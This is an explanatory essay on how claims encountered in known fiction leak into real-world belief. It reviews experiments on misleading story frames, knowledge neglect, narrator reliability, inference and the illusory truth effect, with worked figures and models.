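# How facts and falsehoods pass from fiction into real-world belief

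## What does it mean for a claim to pass from fiction into belief?

People learn about the world partly from novels, films, television dramas and games that they know are invented. Some of what they pick up is true, as when a historical novel teaches a reader roughly when a war began, and some is false. Psychologists study this learning by having people read short stories and then answer questions about the real world. In one recurring example, a character says he would like to cross "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean", though the largest is the Pacific. A few minutes later, the reader takes a general-knowledge quiz and names the Atlantic as the world's largest ocean, despite having known throughout that the story was fiction.

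Fiction-to-belief leakage, or leakage for short, occurs when a person meets a claim in a story they know to be fictional and then uses or believes it as a claim about the real world. The definition includes use because people can use a claim without quite believing it. True claims leak as well as false ones. In the example above, a claim would also have leaked if the character had spoken of the Pacific and the reader had learned the right answer from him.

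### Fiction, lies and errors

*Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) defines information as fictional when it comes from an act of imagination and the person who remembers it believes it to be "decoupled" from the real world. Decoupled information is not meant to be checked against reality, so it does not matter whether it is true or whether the things in it exist. The absence of Hogwarts from registers of British schools, for example, is not an error in the Harry Potter books. The definition covers novels, plays, comics, computer games, children's pretend play, ironic remarks and daydreams. It does not require a plot, since a person can make up an animal without making up a story about it.

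This definition depends on how the person who remembers the information understands it. When Orson Welles broadcast his radio version of *The War of the Worlds* in 1938, some listeners believed that Martians were invading. They mistook fiction for fact, as Gander and colleagues note, but this was not leakage because they did not know they were hearing a play. The ocean case is leakage because the reader knew the story was fiction and believed the claim anyway.

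Lies, honest errors and fake news fall outside the definition of fiction because they are about the real world. Liars and people who invent news reports want others to accept their claims as true, and someone who misremembers a date is wrong about the past. A physicist's frictionless surface also falls outside the definition. No physicist thinks such a surface exists, but physicists use it to describe real ones. It makes sense to check all of these against reality. Information also doesn't become fiction when someone discovers that it is false. Gander and colleagues discuss people who vividly remember an event and later learn that it never happened. These people now regard the memory as false, but they did not form it as make-believe.

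The ocean sentence is hard to classify in this scheme. Experimenters call it misinformation, a word for false claims about the world, yet it appears in a work of fiction, where truth is supposed to be irrelevant. Either description can be right, depending on how the reader takes the sentence. The information is fictional if the reader thinks "in this story, the Atlantic is the largest ocean", but it is a false claim about the Earth if the reader assumes the author used real geography for the setting. The wording doesn't show which reading is correct, because an author could write the same sentence whether they enlarged the Atlantic on purpose or got the fact wrong.

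### Sorting a story claim by claim

Almost every story mixes fact with invention. Gander and colleagues describe a work of fiction as a hierarchy of pieces, each with its own status. A novel can contain both real and invented events. An invented event can involve a real person, such as a president of the United States, and that person can have both real and invented traits. Dropped objects fall in stories much as they do in the real world, and a reader may reasonably expect the characters' grief or jealousy to resemble real people's.

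Whether a work is labelled fact or fiction is a poor guide to whether a particular claim in it is true. The label roughly reflects which kind of material predominates, along with the convention that documentaries are factual and feature films are fictional. An educational children's book with a talking animal in it may contain a lot of accurate biology. So even a reader who remembers that a claim came from a novel does not yet know whether it is true. Gander and colleagues think that people mostly keep fact and fiction apart in memory through three mechanisms, each of which can fail.

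Claims in fiction can be context-specific or context-general. A context-specific claim concerns only the story's own people, places and events, while a context-general claim would, if true, also hold outside the story. *Common Belief and Make-Believe*, a paper on truth in fiction, takes up an earlier example from the philosopher David Lewis that involves both kinds. In the Sherlock Holmes story *The Adventure of the Speckled Band*, Holmes concludes that a viper climbed a bell rope and killed someone. The claim that this viper killed this victim is context-specific, but it is closely tied to the context-general claim that vipers can climb ropes, which zoologists reject. One of them, Gans, argued that either the snake must have reached its victim some other way or Holmes had not solved the case. Both options conflict with the common understanding that Holmes is always right. Most readers would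 rather accept his solution within the story, which they can do without changing their beliefs about real snakes. Leakage occurs when a reader accepts the solution and also comes to believe that real vipers climb ropes.

A context-general claim can be about a single thing. "Frankfort is the capital of Kentucky" counts because Kentucky is a real state and the claim is true or false there whatever happens in the plot. A context-general claim can also be false, like the one about vipers. One sentence can contain both kinds of claim. When the character hopes to cross "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean", his hope is context-specific and the ranking of the oceans is context-general. The ranking can affect how a reader later answers a quiz question, whereas the hope is only part of the story.

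### Answering, rating, feeling and acting

Researchers have looked for leakage in four kinds of response, and they are easy to run together.

In a quiz, the reader has to produce an answer. Researchers count it as a misinformation answer if it is the wrong answer given in the story. After the ocean story, "the Atlantic" is a misinformation answer. "The Indian Ocean" is also wrong, but the story probably didn't cause that error. In a rating task, the experimenter supplies a claim, such as that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs, and the reader judges whether it is true or how true it is. An attitude is an evaluation more than a factual judgement. Gander and colleagues give the example of a viewer who picks up from cartoons the attitude that physical violence does no serious injury. Researchers can also look at action, such as whether someone who has watched a drama about an illness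 gets tested for it.

Fiction can change people's behaviour without changing their factual beliefs. Gander and colleagues mention the fear of dark places that can follow a horror film. A person who avoids the cellar that evening may be quite certain that there is nothing in it. It is also common for beliefs to change without a change in behaviour, as when people become convinced that they ought to exercise more but don't.

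Quiz answers are the easiest evidence to over-interpret. Gander and colleagues write that readers of the ocean story "later came to believe" that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, but a quiz records only a written answer. A reader can give that answer simply because the name comes to mind and nothing seems wrong with it, and a name seen ten minutes earlier comes to mind easily. The reader may have no settled view about oceans, or may suspect that the experimenter is really testing memory for the stories and answer from the story. Experimenters often ask people not to guess and to leave a question blank if they do not know the answer. This helps somewhat, but people will not think of an answer as a guess if it feels familiar.

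Belief in the ordinary sense involves more than giving an answer on a quiz. Someone who believed that the Atlantic was the largest ocean would give the same answer next month, would use it to work out which of two oceans covers more of the globe, and might bet money on it. One quiz answer is no evidence of any of that. It does show that the reader can now retrieve the claim and offer it as a fact, which matters even without belief, because a pupil who writes "the Atlantic" in an exam loses the mark either way.

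Truth ratings come closer to measuring belief, since readers at least have to judge whether a claim is true, but they have a weakness too. *More than true or false*, a study of how readers process claims about scientific issues, draws on Brashier and Marsh's work on quick judgements of truth. People base these judgements on how often claims in general turn out to be true, how easily the sentence reads, and whether it agrees with what they happen to have in mind. A sentence is easier to read the second time, so a higher rating after a story may reflect a belief about the world or only familiarity with the wording.

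There may also be no clear answer to whether a reader believes a claim from fiction. Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, used short stories to introduce made-up facts. Their first experiment showed that these facts affected readers' judgements about beliefs. Their second showed that readers nonetheless kept the facts partly separate from their other knowledge, and Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers form "hybrid representations", which are only partly integrated with that knowledge. Some of the evidence in this line of work comes from response times. Readers take longer to reject a false statement, such as that mental illnesses are contagious, if they have met it in a story. A reader who rejects a statement slowly does not believe it in the ordinary sense, but the story has evidently affected how they judge it.

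### Two research traditions, and the need for a baseline

Most of the experiments belong to one of two traditions. The first studies memory for facts in stories, and *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) is an early landmark in it. Subjects read short stories containing information about the real world and were tested after a short delay on what they had taken from them. The facts in this tradition tend to be small and incidental to the plot, such as the size of the Atlantic. Researchers mainly want to know what readers store, what they retrieve, and whether they can tell where it came from.

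The other tradition studies narrative persuasion, meaning change in beliefs, attitudes or intentions that a story causes. Here the claims more often concern health, crime or a group of people, and what happens to the characters may support them. Researchers usually measure readers' agreement or attitudes, compare them with those of people who read a different story, and look at how absorbed the readers were to explain the results. Results from the two traditions are hard to compare because one set is expressed as extra wrong answers per hundred questions and the other as a shift of a fraction of a point in average agreement, with no way to convert between them.

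For factual claims the standard design uses three versions, or frames, of the same story sentence.

| Frame | The sentence in the story |
|---|---|
| Misleading | He hoped to cross the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean. |
| Accurate | He hoped to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. |
| Neutral | He hoped to cross the world's largest ocean. |

Each reader sees a given fact in only one frame. The experimenters rotate the frames across readers so that every fact appears equally often in each frame. A difference between frames therefore cannot be due to one set of facts being harder than another.

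The accurate frame is included because people also learn truths from fiction, and an experiment with only misleading sentences would capture only the harm. *Taking the unreal seriously* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) describes both possibilities: commentators worry that television shows such as *Law and Order* shape what American jurors expect of a court, while historical novels and educational children's books pass on real knowledge.

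Why have a neutral frame as well? Some people think that the Atlantic is the largest ocean without any help from a story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35 of every 100 readers write "the Atlantic" after the misleading frame and 10 of every 100 do so after the neutral one. The misleading sentence then accounts for 25 of the 35 errors, and the other 10 would have occurred anyway. Comparing the misleading frame with the accurate one would give a different and less useful figure. If only 4 in 100 make the error after reading the accurate sentence, that gap is 31, but it mixes two effects. Write M, N and A for the shares of misinformation answers after the misleading, neutral and accurate frames. Then

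M − A = (M − N) + (N − A),

which in the example is 31 = 25 + 6. The 25 are errors that the misleading sentence added. The 6 are errors that the accurate sentence prevented. Only M − N measures the leakage of the false claim.

The neutral frame is also a better baseline than a group of people who read nothing. Its readers follow the same plot, spend about as long on it and even think briefly about the world's largest ocean, so the only difference is that they don't see the ocean's name.

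The neutral frame lets a researcher estimate how many people would have made the error anyway, but it does not show whether a particular reader who wrote "the Atlantic" knew the right answer before reading the story. To find that out, the researcher has to ask beforehand. *More than true or false* describes an experiment in which Fazio and colleagues did this. They asked participants simple questions, including one about the largest ocean, then two weeks later had them read stories containing plausible errors and asked again. If someone answered "the Pacific" the first time and "the Atlantic" the second, the mistake cannot come from ignorance, unless the first answer was a lucky guess.

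## Do readers pick up false facts from stories even when they know better?

People use a story's false facts on a quiz even when they know the story is invented. It is harder to establish whether already knowing the right answer helps. If most of the people who answer that the Atlantic is the largest ocean didn't know the right answer beforehand, the story has filled a gap in their knowledge, which is a smaller problem than overriding something they knew.

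Later work followed the pattern of three experiments that Marsh and colleagues reported in 2003. Houts (2021), whose master's thesis *Facts from Fiction* adapted the same stories, notes that the experiments used all three frames and included an unrelated visual task before the quiz. Accurate frames made subjects more likely to give the right answer, and misleading frames made them more likely to give the story's wrong one. These effects occurred with both obscure and better-known facts, and were stronger when subjects read the stories repeatedly.

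Marsh and colleagues also tested people after a week. By then the effects of the stories were strongest for questions that had already been on the first test. Some of what lasted may have been the subjects' memory of their own answers, since writing an answer such as "the Atlantic" once is practice at producing it again. People aren't usually quizzed on a novel right after finishing it, so the one-week results could overstate how long errors from ordinary reading last.

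Subjects knew they were using information from the stories. Yet, oddly, reading a story also made them more likely to say that they had known the fact before the experiment, even when it was a wrong answer that people rarely gave without having read the story. Very few of them can really have known these "facts" beforehand. This is also some evidence against the suspicion that subjects were only copying from the story because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Someone doing that has no obvious reason to claim they knew the answer all along, except perhaps to look well informed.

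### A worked example

A set of experiments from 2022, designed to compare reliable and unreliable narrators, tested all three frames. In the first experiment, 72 undergraduates each read two stories, "The Doctor Game" and "Ocean Voyage", at their own pace. Each story contained 12 facts, and every reader saw eight of the 24 facts in a misleading frame, eight in an accurate one and eight in a neutral one. After each story they spent five minutes putting digits or letters in order, so that they would not still be holding the story in mind during the test. The test covered the 24 facts and 28 unrelated ones, with the usual instruction to leave a question blank instead of guessing.

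The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer. The bottom row is 100 minus the sum of the two rows above it.

| Answer on the test | Misleading frame | Neutral frame | Accurate frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation answer | 36.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Right answer | 21.2 | 30.6 | 51.4 |
| Blank, or some other wrong answer | 42.3 | 64.8 | 45.1 |

Leakage of the false claims is the misleading-frame figure in the top row minus the neutral-frame figure, or 36.5 − 4.6 = 31.9 points. Reading a false claim in a story raised a student's chance of giving that particular wrong answer from about one in twenty to more than one in three.

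Right answers fell by much less, from 30.6 to 21.2 per cent, or 9.4 points. The other 22.5 points came out of the bottom row:

31.9 = 9.4 + 22.5.

So about 70 per cent of the extra misinformation answers replaced blanks and other errors. Most of these were probably blanks, because students left 42 per cent of the questions about story facts unanswered. Typically, then, students used the story's false answer where they would otherwise have left a blank, rather than in place of a correct answer, even though they had been told to leave questions blank when unsure.

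Misleading frames displaced roughly a third of the correct answers and a similar share of the blanks and other errors, which suggests that knowing the facts gave students little protection. After neutral frames, 30.6 per cent of answers were right, and misleading frames reduced that share by 9.4 points, or 31 per cent. Blanks and other errors made up 64.8 per cent, and misleading frames reduced that share by 22.5 points, or 35 per cent. Most of the displaced answers were blanks or other errors because there were more of them to displace.

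True sentences influenced readers about as much as false ones. Right answers rose from 30.6 per cent after neutral frames to 51.4 per cent after accurate ones, a gain of 20.8 points. The gain for false sentences was larger, at 31.9 points, but nearly a third of the answers were already right and could not improve. On a rough measure that allows for this, accurate frames changed 30 per cent of the answers that were not already right, and misleading frames changed 33 per cent of those that were not already the story's error.

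These sums cover groups of answers, so they can't show what happened to any one student. Perhaps most of the right answers that disappeared were shaky ones that the student would have got wrong on another day.

### Errors that replace correct answers

Testing the same people before they read the stories avoids this problem. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) did so in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, and participants later reproduced story errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb" in answer to questions they had got right two weeks before reading.

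Readers gave the story's wrong answers even to questions they had first answered correctly with the highest level of confidence. This makes it unlikely that their first answers were lucky guesses, which would be the natural explanation if only hesitant answers had changed. Misinformation answers also increased by the same amount for facts that people had known and facts that they had not, as expected from the arithmetic in the narrator experiment. Fazio and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge "offered no protection".

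Fazio and colleagues' conclusion is about how many errors the stories added. Someone who knows about Edison may still do better on the final test than someone who has never heard of him. In the narrator experiment, readers given misleading frames still gave about two thirds of the right answers expected after neutral ones. A changed answer also does not show that the knowledge is gone. A person who writes "Franklin" today may still have "Edison" in memory, and may produce it next month or when somebody asks "are you sure?". Fazio and colleagues showed that people who can give the right answer sometimes give a story's wrong one instead, which is knowledge neglect.

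Other experiments also suggest that knowing better does little to stop readers from picking up false facts from stories. In *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) describe the effect as robust even when the errors contradict well-known facts. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), a warning that fiction contains errors did not reduce students' reliance on the stories.

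### Does it matter who is telling the story?

If readers treat a story's narrator as a kind of informant, they should pick up fewer false facts from a narrator who seems untrustworthy. The 2022 experiments tested this with two versions of each story that contained the same facts. In one version of "The Doctor Game", the narrator has an excellent memory and studied hard at school. In the other, she is forgetful and barely paid attention.

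Students gave misinformation answers 40.6 per cent of the time when the misleading sentence came from a reliable narrator and 32.3 per cent of the time when it came from an unreliable one. They did trust the reliable narrators more, rating them 4.83 out of 7 for trust, compared with 3.61 for the unreliable ones. But the difference in answers was modest, and students still gave misinformation answers about seven times as often after unreliable narrators as after neutral frames, where the rate was 4.6 per cent.

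Most of the difference came from one story. Making the narrator unreliable lowered misinformation answers by 13.9 points in "The Doctor Game" but by only 2.8 in "Ocean Voyage". There were too few answers to test that contrast properly, but it may be because the medical student's two versions differed in expertise, while the ocean traveller's differed in personality. She was thoughtful and kind in one version and an oddball in the other, and readers could still think an oddball knew a lot about the sea.

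The next experiment therefore focused on expertise. Fifty-two students read a single story told by a character called Wanda. A full-page introduction first described her either as intelligent with an excellent memory or as absent-minded and inclined to leave out or invent details. Students repeated the story's errors in 53.4 per cent of answers when Wanda was described as credible and in 39.4 per cent when she was not. Those who read the less credible version also gave more correct answers to the same questions, 25.1 per cent against 13.2. Distrust of the narrator seems to have led some of them to rely on what they already knew.

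Students may have deliberately adjusted their answers to the narrator, because the introduction told them that the researchers were interested in "what people think about storytellers". To make this kind of deliberation harder, a further experiment with 105 students presented the story one line at a time, with no going back, and replaced the written quiz with statements to judge true or false as quickly as possible. They took about three seconds on average. The narrator still affected their answers under time pressure. They called the story's false claims true 70.9 per cent of the time after the credible Wanda and 57.6 per cent after the less credible one.

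The high percentages in that last experiment don't measure the story's effect alone, because students also accepted 42 per cent of false statements that had nothing to do with the story. That is unsurprising when the errors are plausible and there are only two possible responses. Across both versions of Wanda, students accepted 64 per cent of the story's errors, so reading them added about 22 points. This estimate is less secure than the one from the first experiment, because the 42 per cent comes from different facts rather than from the same facts in a neutral frame.

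In a separate study, Houts tried to make narrators unreliable without describing their character, and got a different result. Each of 18 short stories contained three claims. The first two were either both true or both absurd (for example, that the Titanic was the Pilgrims' first boat). The third was true, plausibly false (the Atlantic is the largest ocean) or absurdly false (the Red Sea is the largest ocean). Among the 128 students whose data Houts analysed, the earlier absurdities made no detectable difference to how often students later gave the story's wrong answer. But when the third claim was true, students gave the right answer almost 10 percentage points less often if the first two had been absurd than if they had been true.

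Taken at face value, the absurdities made readers less likely to accept true facts but didn't protect them from false ones, which would be strange. The study may have been too small to detect the protection. Houts's simulations showed that the study needed 180 participants, and each student read only three stories in each of the six combinations. Or readers may need to be told that a narrator is unreliable. A narrator who says she has a poor memory tells them directly, whereas readers of Houts's stories had to notice the mistakes, blame them on the narrator and apply that judgement to the next fact. If so, the results with Wanda may overstate how much protection readers get from the unreliable narrators of real novels, who seldom say they are unreliable.

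### Conclusions that the story never states

A false claim could do more damage if readers reasoned from it as well as repeating it. In an invented example, one character says that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and some pages later another says that the deepest trench on Earth is in the largest ocean. The second remark is true, but a reader who combines the two will conclude that the deepest trench is in the Atlantic, which is false and which neither character said.

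Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, built stories around pairs of references like this and then asked readers general-knowledge questions about the conclusions. Readers drew the conclusions and remembered them on the test, whether the conclusions were true or false and whether the two references were adjacent or many sentences apart.

The story never states these false conclusions, so readers can't have simply copied them. They must have understood a false claim and combined it with something else, which makes copying a less likely explanation for the quiz results as a whole. The usual method also undercounts what readers take from a story, because a researcher who tests only the 24 planted facts will miss whatever readers worked out from them. But readers have to make inferences to follow any plot, so drawing a conclusion doesn't mean they believe it about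 the real world.

### Older readers and failing memory

If readers picked up false facts from stories because their memory failed, people with poorer memories should pick up more of them. In a 2005 study, Marsh and colleagues gave stories to healthy younger adults, healthy older adults, and people with very mild or mild dementia of the Alzheimer type. Participants both heard and read the stories.

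Correct references to relatively well-known facts in the stories helped every group, including the people with dementia, answer questions about those facts. Healthy older adults also picked up errors from incorrect references, but fewer than younger adults did. The stories had less effect overall on the people with dementia.

Marsh and colleagues base their explanation on two kinds of memory. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as the names of oceans and capitals, and episodic memory holds particular experiences, such as having read a certain story this morning. A correct reference to a familiar fact only has to activate something already in semantic memory. A false claim has no such entry, so to repeat it a person must remember something from the story itself, which depends more on episodic memory. People with good memories are therefore better able to pick up errors from fiction.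 This would also explain why undergraduates, who supply most of the data in this field, might show larger effects than the general public.

The people with dementia in the study showed the largest effects when the situation reminded them that the stories might contain the answers. The size of the effect in all of these quizzes thus depends partly on whether the person being tested thinks of the story as a place to look. Healthy students who read stories about oceans and then answer questions about oceans hardly need a reminder, so the effect could be smaller for someone who is asked the same question in a pub a month later.

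### Beyond the classroom

Researchers can fix both the reliance on students and the lack of clear instructions about where answers should come from. Salovich, Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world*, wrote 39 stories for use with online participants. Each is 125 to 150 words long and consists mostly of a conversation between two characters, such as neighbours who meet when one is collecting her mail. Each story has two versions, one containing an accurate claim about how the world works (brushing your teeth improves gum health) and the other an inaccurate one (brushing your teeth can lead to gum disease).

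Salovich and colleagues checked beforehand how many people knew the truth about each topic. About nine in ten knew the facts about toothbrushing and the benefits of aerobic exercise. Fewer than half knew that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would do little harm. On some topics, such as vitamin C as a treatment for colds, people tended to believe the false version.

In the main experiments, each participant read 26 of the stories and answered an attention-check question after each. They then judged 39 statements true or false, 13 of them on topics from stories they had not read. The instructions called this a general-knowledge assessment and asked people to answer from their prior knowledge. The table shows the percentage of wrong judgements.

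| Participants | After an inaccurate story | No story on the topic | After an accurate story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 US adults, matched to the census | 50 | 34 | 29 |
| 42 online workers | 38 | 29 | 23 |
| 133 online workers, who also rated their confidence | 44 | 38 | 36 |

False claims led to more errors in all three groups, so the effect is not limited to students. It appears even when people are told to rely on what they already knew. After reading a false claim, the census-matched adults did no better than a coin toss. The benefit of accurate stories was smaller, and in the largest group it could have been due to chance.

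The size of the harm is much less certain than its existence. It was 16 percentage points in the census-matched group, 9 in the smaller group of online workers and only 6 in the larger one. Salovich and colleagues suggest that having to rate one's confidence may have changed how people approached the test in the last experiment. The census-matched group had only 62 people, so it gives an imprecise estimate for the adult population even though it matched the census on age, gender and race. None of these figures can be compared directly with the 31.9 points from the narrator experiment, because a person guessing between true and false will be right half the time, while a person facing an open question can leave it blank. The stories also differ, since the characters in the short conversations discuss the claim itself, which makes it hard to miss, whereas the size of the Atlantic takes up only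 half a sentence.

### Less sure of the truth, surer of the error

A misleading story may affect even readers who still give the right answer afterwards. An earlier study by Salovich's group, published in 2021, looked for this effect in people's confidence. Participants read a 19-page story called "The Kidnapping", in which college students make 16 claims about the world in conversations over a day, half of them false. The participants then judged statements related to those claims and said how confident they were in each judgement.

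These participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, as people usually are. The difference shrank after they read a false claim, as they became surer of their mistaken judgements and less sure of their correct ones.

Salovich and colleagues tried to repeat this with the 133 online workers, who rated their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (sure of the response), and found a similar pattern. On a transformed version of the scale, confidence in right judgements exceeded confidence in wrong ones by 1.76 when people had read an accurate claim or nothing on the topic, and by 0.98 when they had read a false claim. But the test for a narrower gap gave a p-value of .07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about seven times in a hundred, and researchers conventionally require fewer than five. The replication supports the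 2021 result but is not strong evidence by itself.

Average confidence was 4.15 out of 5 both after inaccurate stories and on topics that people had not read about. People became more confident in their errors and less confident in their correct judgements, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. These changes would matter in practice because people use their own confidence to decide when to look something up. Someone who comes away from a story fairly certain that exercise isn't good for the heart has less reason to check than someone who feels unsure.

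## Why does a claim stick when the reader knows the story is invented?

Psychologists disagree about why a reader answers "the Atlantic" after reading the ocean story. The reader may have believed the claim on first reading it and never rejected it afterward. They may have known better but failed to use what they knew. Or the error may have arisen only at the quiz, because the newer memory came to mind first.

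### Belief by default

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert drew his account of belief from a disagreement between two seventeenth-century philosophers. Descartes thought that a person first understands a claim and then decides whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim involves accepting it, and that a person can reject it only afterwards. If Spinoza was right, disbelief requires an extra step that takes time and attention, and a busy reader may never get to it.

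In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested whether people understand a statement first and decide later whether to believe it. Their subjects, who thought they were in a study of language learning, read statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words and learned whether each was true or false. On some trials, another task interrupted them while they were processing this. If they do understand first and decide later, interruption should impair memory for true and false statements about equally. Instead, interrupted subjects more often mistook false statements for true ones, with no matching rise in the opposite error.

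Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then looked at decisions, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Subjects read crime reports in which labels marked some statements as false, then recommended prison sentences. Digits crawled across the screen as they read, and some subjects had to watch for the number 5. These distracted subjects recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice that when the false statements made it look worse. For subjects who could ignore the digits, the averages were 6.03 and 7.03 years.

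This applies readily to fiction, since someone following a plot has little attention to spare for geography. But the interruption result could also arise if interrupted subjects sometimes forgot whether a statement was true or false and then guessed "true". They would make more errors on false statements, but not on true ones, even if they had never believed those false statements. The sentencing result is harder to explain this way.

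Gilbert's subjects learned that particular statements were false, but a reader who knows that a story is invented hasn't learned that its claim about the size of the Atlantic is false. The reader therefore has no particular reason to reject the claim, even with plenty of attention to spare.

### Checking while reading

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann replied to Gilbert in 2009 that background knowledge lets readers reject some falsehoods at once. Gilbert's subjects had no such knowledge to use, because the claims they read were about the meanings of unfamiliar words, such as that one meant "star".

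*More than true or false* describes their evidence, which came from what they called the epistemic Stroop task. (In the original Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and slow down if the word spells a different colour.) In the epistemic version, participants read simple statements one word at a time and judged whether the last word was spelled correctly. The truth of the statement was irrelevant to the task, yet people took longer to answer "yes, correctly spelled" when the statement was plainly false. They had apparently noticed the falsehood without trying to, and it made it harder to say yes.

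A defender of Gilbert can fairly reply that a slow "yes" doesn't rule out a moment of acceptance beforehand. But that moment explains leakage only if rejection takes enough effort that readers often skip it, and here they seem to have rejected false statements while busy with spelling.

Researchers call this routine checking validation. In one influential model, a sentence first reactivates related material in long-term memory, then the reader connects the sentence with that material and checks whether the two agree. These steps overlap, and the check may continue after the reader has moved on. Memories come back only if they have enough in common with the text, which might explain how a reader misses the error in the ocean sentence. If the words bring back storms, shipping and the Atlantic's great width, nothing the reader has recalled contradicts the sentence. The reader would catch the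 error only if the words also brought the Pacific to mind.

When readers validate a claim, they also test it against their beliefs, which may be wrong. In *More than true or false*, 84 participants did the spelling task with claims about disputed scientific issues. False claims slowed the "yes" response when they went against a participant's beliefs, but caused no significant delay compared with true claims when they agreed with those beliefs. A larger experiment with 226 participants found the same pattern after accounting for prior knowledge. So a false claim in a story may pass the check because it agrees with what the reader already believes.

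Stories added as many errors about facts people had known as about facts they hadn't, which the validation account doesn't easily explain. Readers who knew that the Pacific was the largest ocean could have caught the mistake. Either they didn't recall this while reading, or they noticed the conflict and the false claim stayed in memory anyway.

### Having knowledge and not using it

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and it is the standard example of knowledge neglect. People seem to overlook the error because Moses and Noah are roughly similar, both being old men from the Hebrew Bible with a famous story about water. Most people would notice if the question named Napoleon instead.

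The illusion shows that people can read a false presupposition without using what they know, but not that they come to believe it. Hardly anyone comes away believing that Moses built an ark. To study cases where neglecting knowledge raises belief, or at least ratings of truth, researchers have turned to the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement to be true more often if they have met it before. In a typical experiment, people rate how interesting some statements are and later judge those statements, mixed with new ones, as true or false. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

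The usual explanation is that people process a repeated statement more easily and take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. Researchers long assumed that this mattered only when people didn't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues tested the assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), using general norms to estimate what people know and also checking what each participant knew. Participants rated repeated statements as truer even when they knew the correct answer. In a later experiment, reported in *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a cue meant to motivate participants did not reduce the effect, even when they had the relevant knowledge.

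Fazio and colleagues went on to ask which comes first when a person has both knowledge and a feeling of fluency. They compared two models, each with three probabilities. K is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge and so answers correctly. F is the chance that they rely on fluency and so answer "true". G is the chance that, with neither to go on, they guess "true". If people consult knowledge first, they call a false statement true with probability

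(1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G.

If they consult fluency first, the probability is

F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

The second expression is larger by KF, the chance that someone has the knowledge but relies on fluency anyway. For true statements the two models give the same answer, because knowledge and fluency both lead to "true". The table shows an example with invented values, where K is 0.6, G is 0.5, and F is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones.

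| Percentage judged "true" | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| False statements | 20 | 24 | 36 |

If people consult their knowledge first, repetition makes them a little more likely to call any claim true, but the gap between how often they say "true" to true claims and to false ones stays at 60 points. If they rely first on fluency, meaning how easily they process the claim, the gap shrinks to 48. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data and the knowledge-first model did not.

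In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), Shechter and Klauer objected that the original knowledge-first model used the same value of K for true and false statements, although it is probably easier to recognise a truth than to catch a falsehood. "A glider is an airplane without an engine" resembles what a person has in memory. "A helicopter is an airplane without an engine" resembles it less, and the person also has to notice that it conflicts with what they know. Once Shechter and Klauer allowed K to differ, the two models explained seven older data sets about equally well. They also noted that the 2015 norms counted a falsehood as "known" even if as few as 60 per cent of people got it right.

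The models differ only over false statements, and most when K is high, so the best test uses falsehoods that almost everyone recognises as false. Shechter and Klauer gave 198 online participants true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. Repetition had its smallest effect on the implausible falsehoods, at 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths. The knowledge-first model fitted these results, but the fluency-first model did not.

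In their other experiment, 126 students saw a cue before each statement. Some cues were helpful, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", and others were irrelevant. Helpful cues made the students much more accurate but did not change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model did better than its rival, but it also failed a standard test of fit. Repetition had affected true statements more than false ones, which neither model predicts.

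By contrast, Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, got results that somewhat favoured the fluency-first model. In three experiments they told participants what share of the statements would be true, and in two they paid for correct answers. The fluency-first model fitted the data from all three. In the last experiment, with 240 participants, it also did better than a knowledge-first model with separate values of K, although their test did not reject the knowledge-first model. It is therefore unsettled whether fluency or knowledge takes priority. But it is not really in dispute that repetition has some effect on people who know better, since it made even Shechter and Klauer's implausible falsehoods seem slightly truer.

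A side result from Schmidt and Heck may matter more for fiction. In their last experiment, the estimate of F for repeated statements was 0.26 when participants expected three quarters of the statements to be true and 0.08 when they expected a quarter to be true. Expectations seem unlikely to change how easy a sentence is to read, so F must measure something besides fluency. Perhaps people rely on familiarity when they think the material is mostly true. Readers who assume that a novelist gets ordinary geography right would be in a similar position, though these experiments did not use stories.

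*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (2025) reports that repetition does not make statements seem truer if people concentrate on accuracy when they first see them. Repetition should still make those statements easier to read, so this is another sign that ease of reading isn't the whole cause. How people process a claim when they first see it evidently matters too, as both Gilbert and the validation researchers would expect.

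### Remembering the claim and forgetting to ask where it came from

A quiz relies on memory more than a true-or-false task does, because people have to produce the answer themselves. Someone who has just read the ocean story has two possible answers in memory, "the Pacific" from years ago and "the Atlantic" from a few minutes ago. The story put "the Atlantic" right beside the words "the world's largest ocean", and the quiz repeats nearly those words, so the recent answer may come to mind first. People tend to trust an answer that comes quickly.

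This account fits the findings that the effect is stronger after repeated reading and weaker in people with dementia. The finding about prior knowledge is again harder to explain, because a well-established answer should be more resistant to a competing one than a shaky answer is. Having been read only minutes earlier may give the story's claim enough of an advantage to beat even strong knowledge, but that advantage should then fade over days, and faster for well-known facts than for obscure ones.

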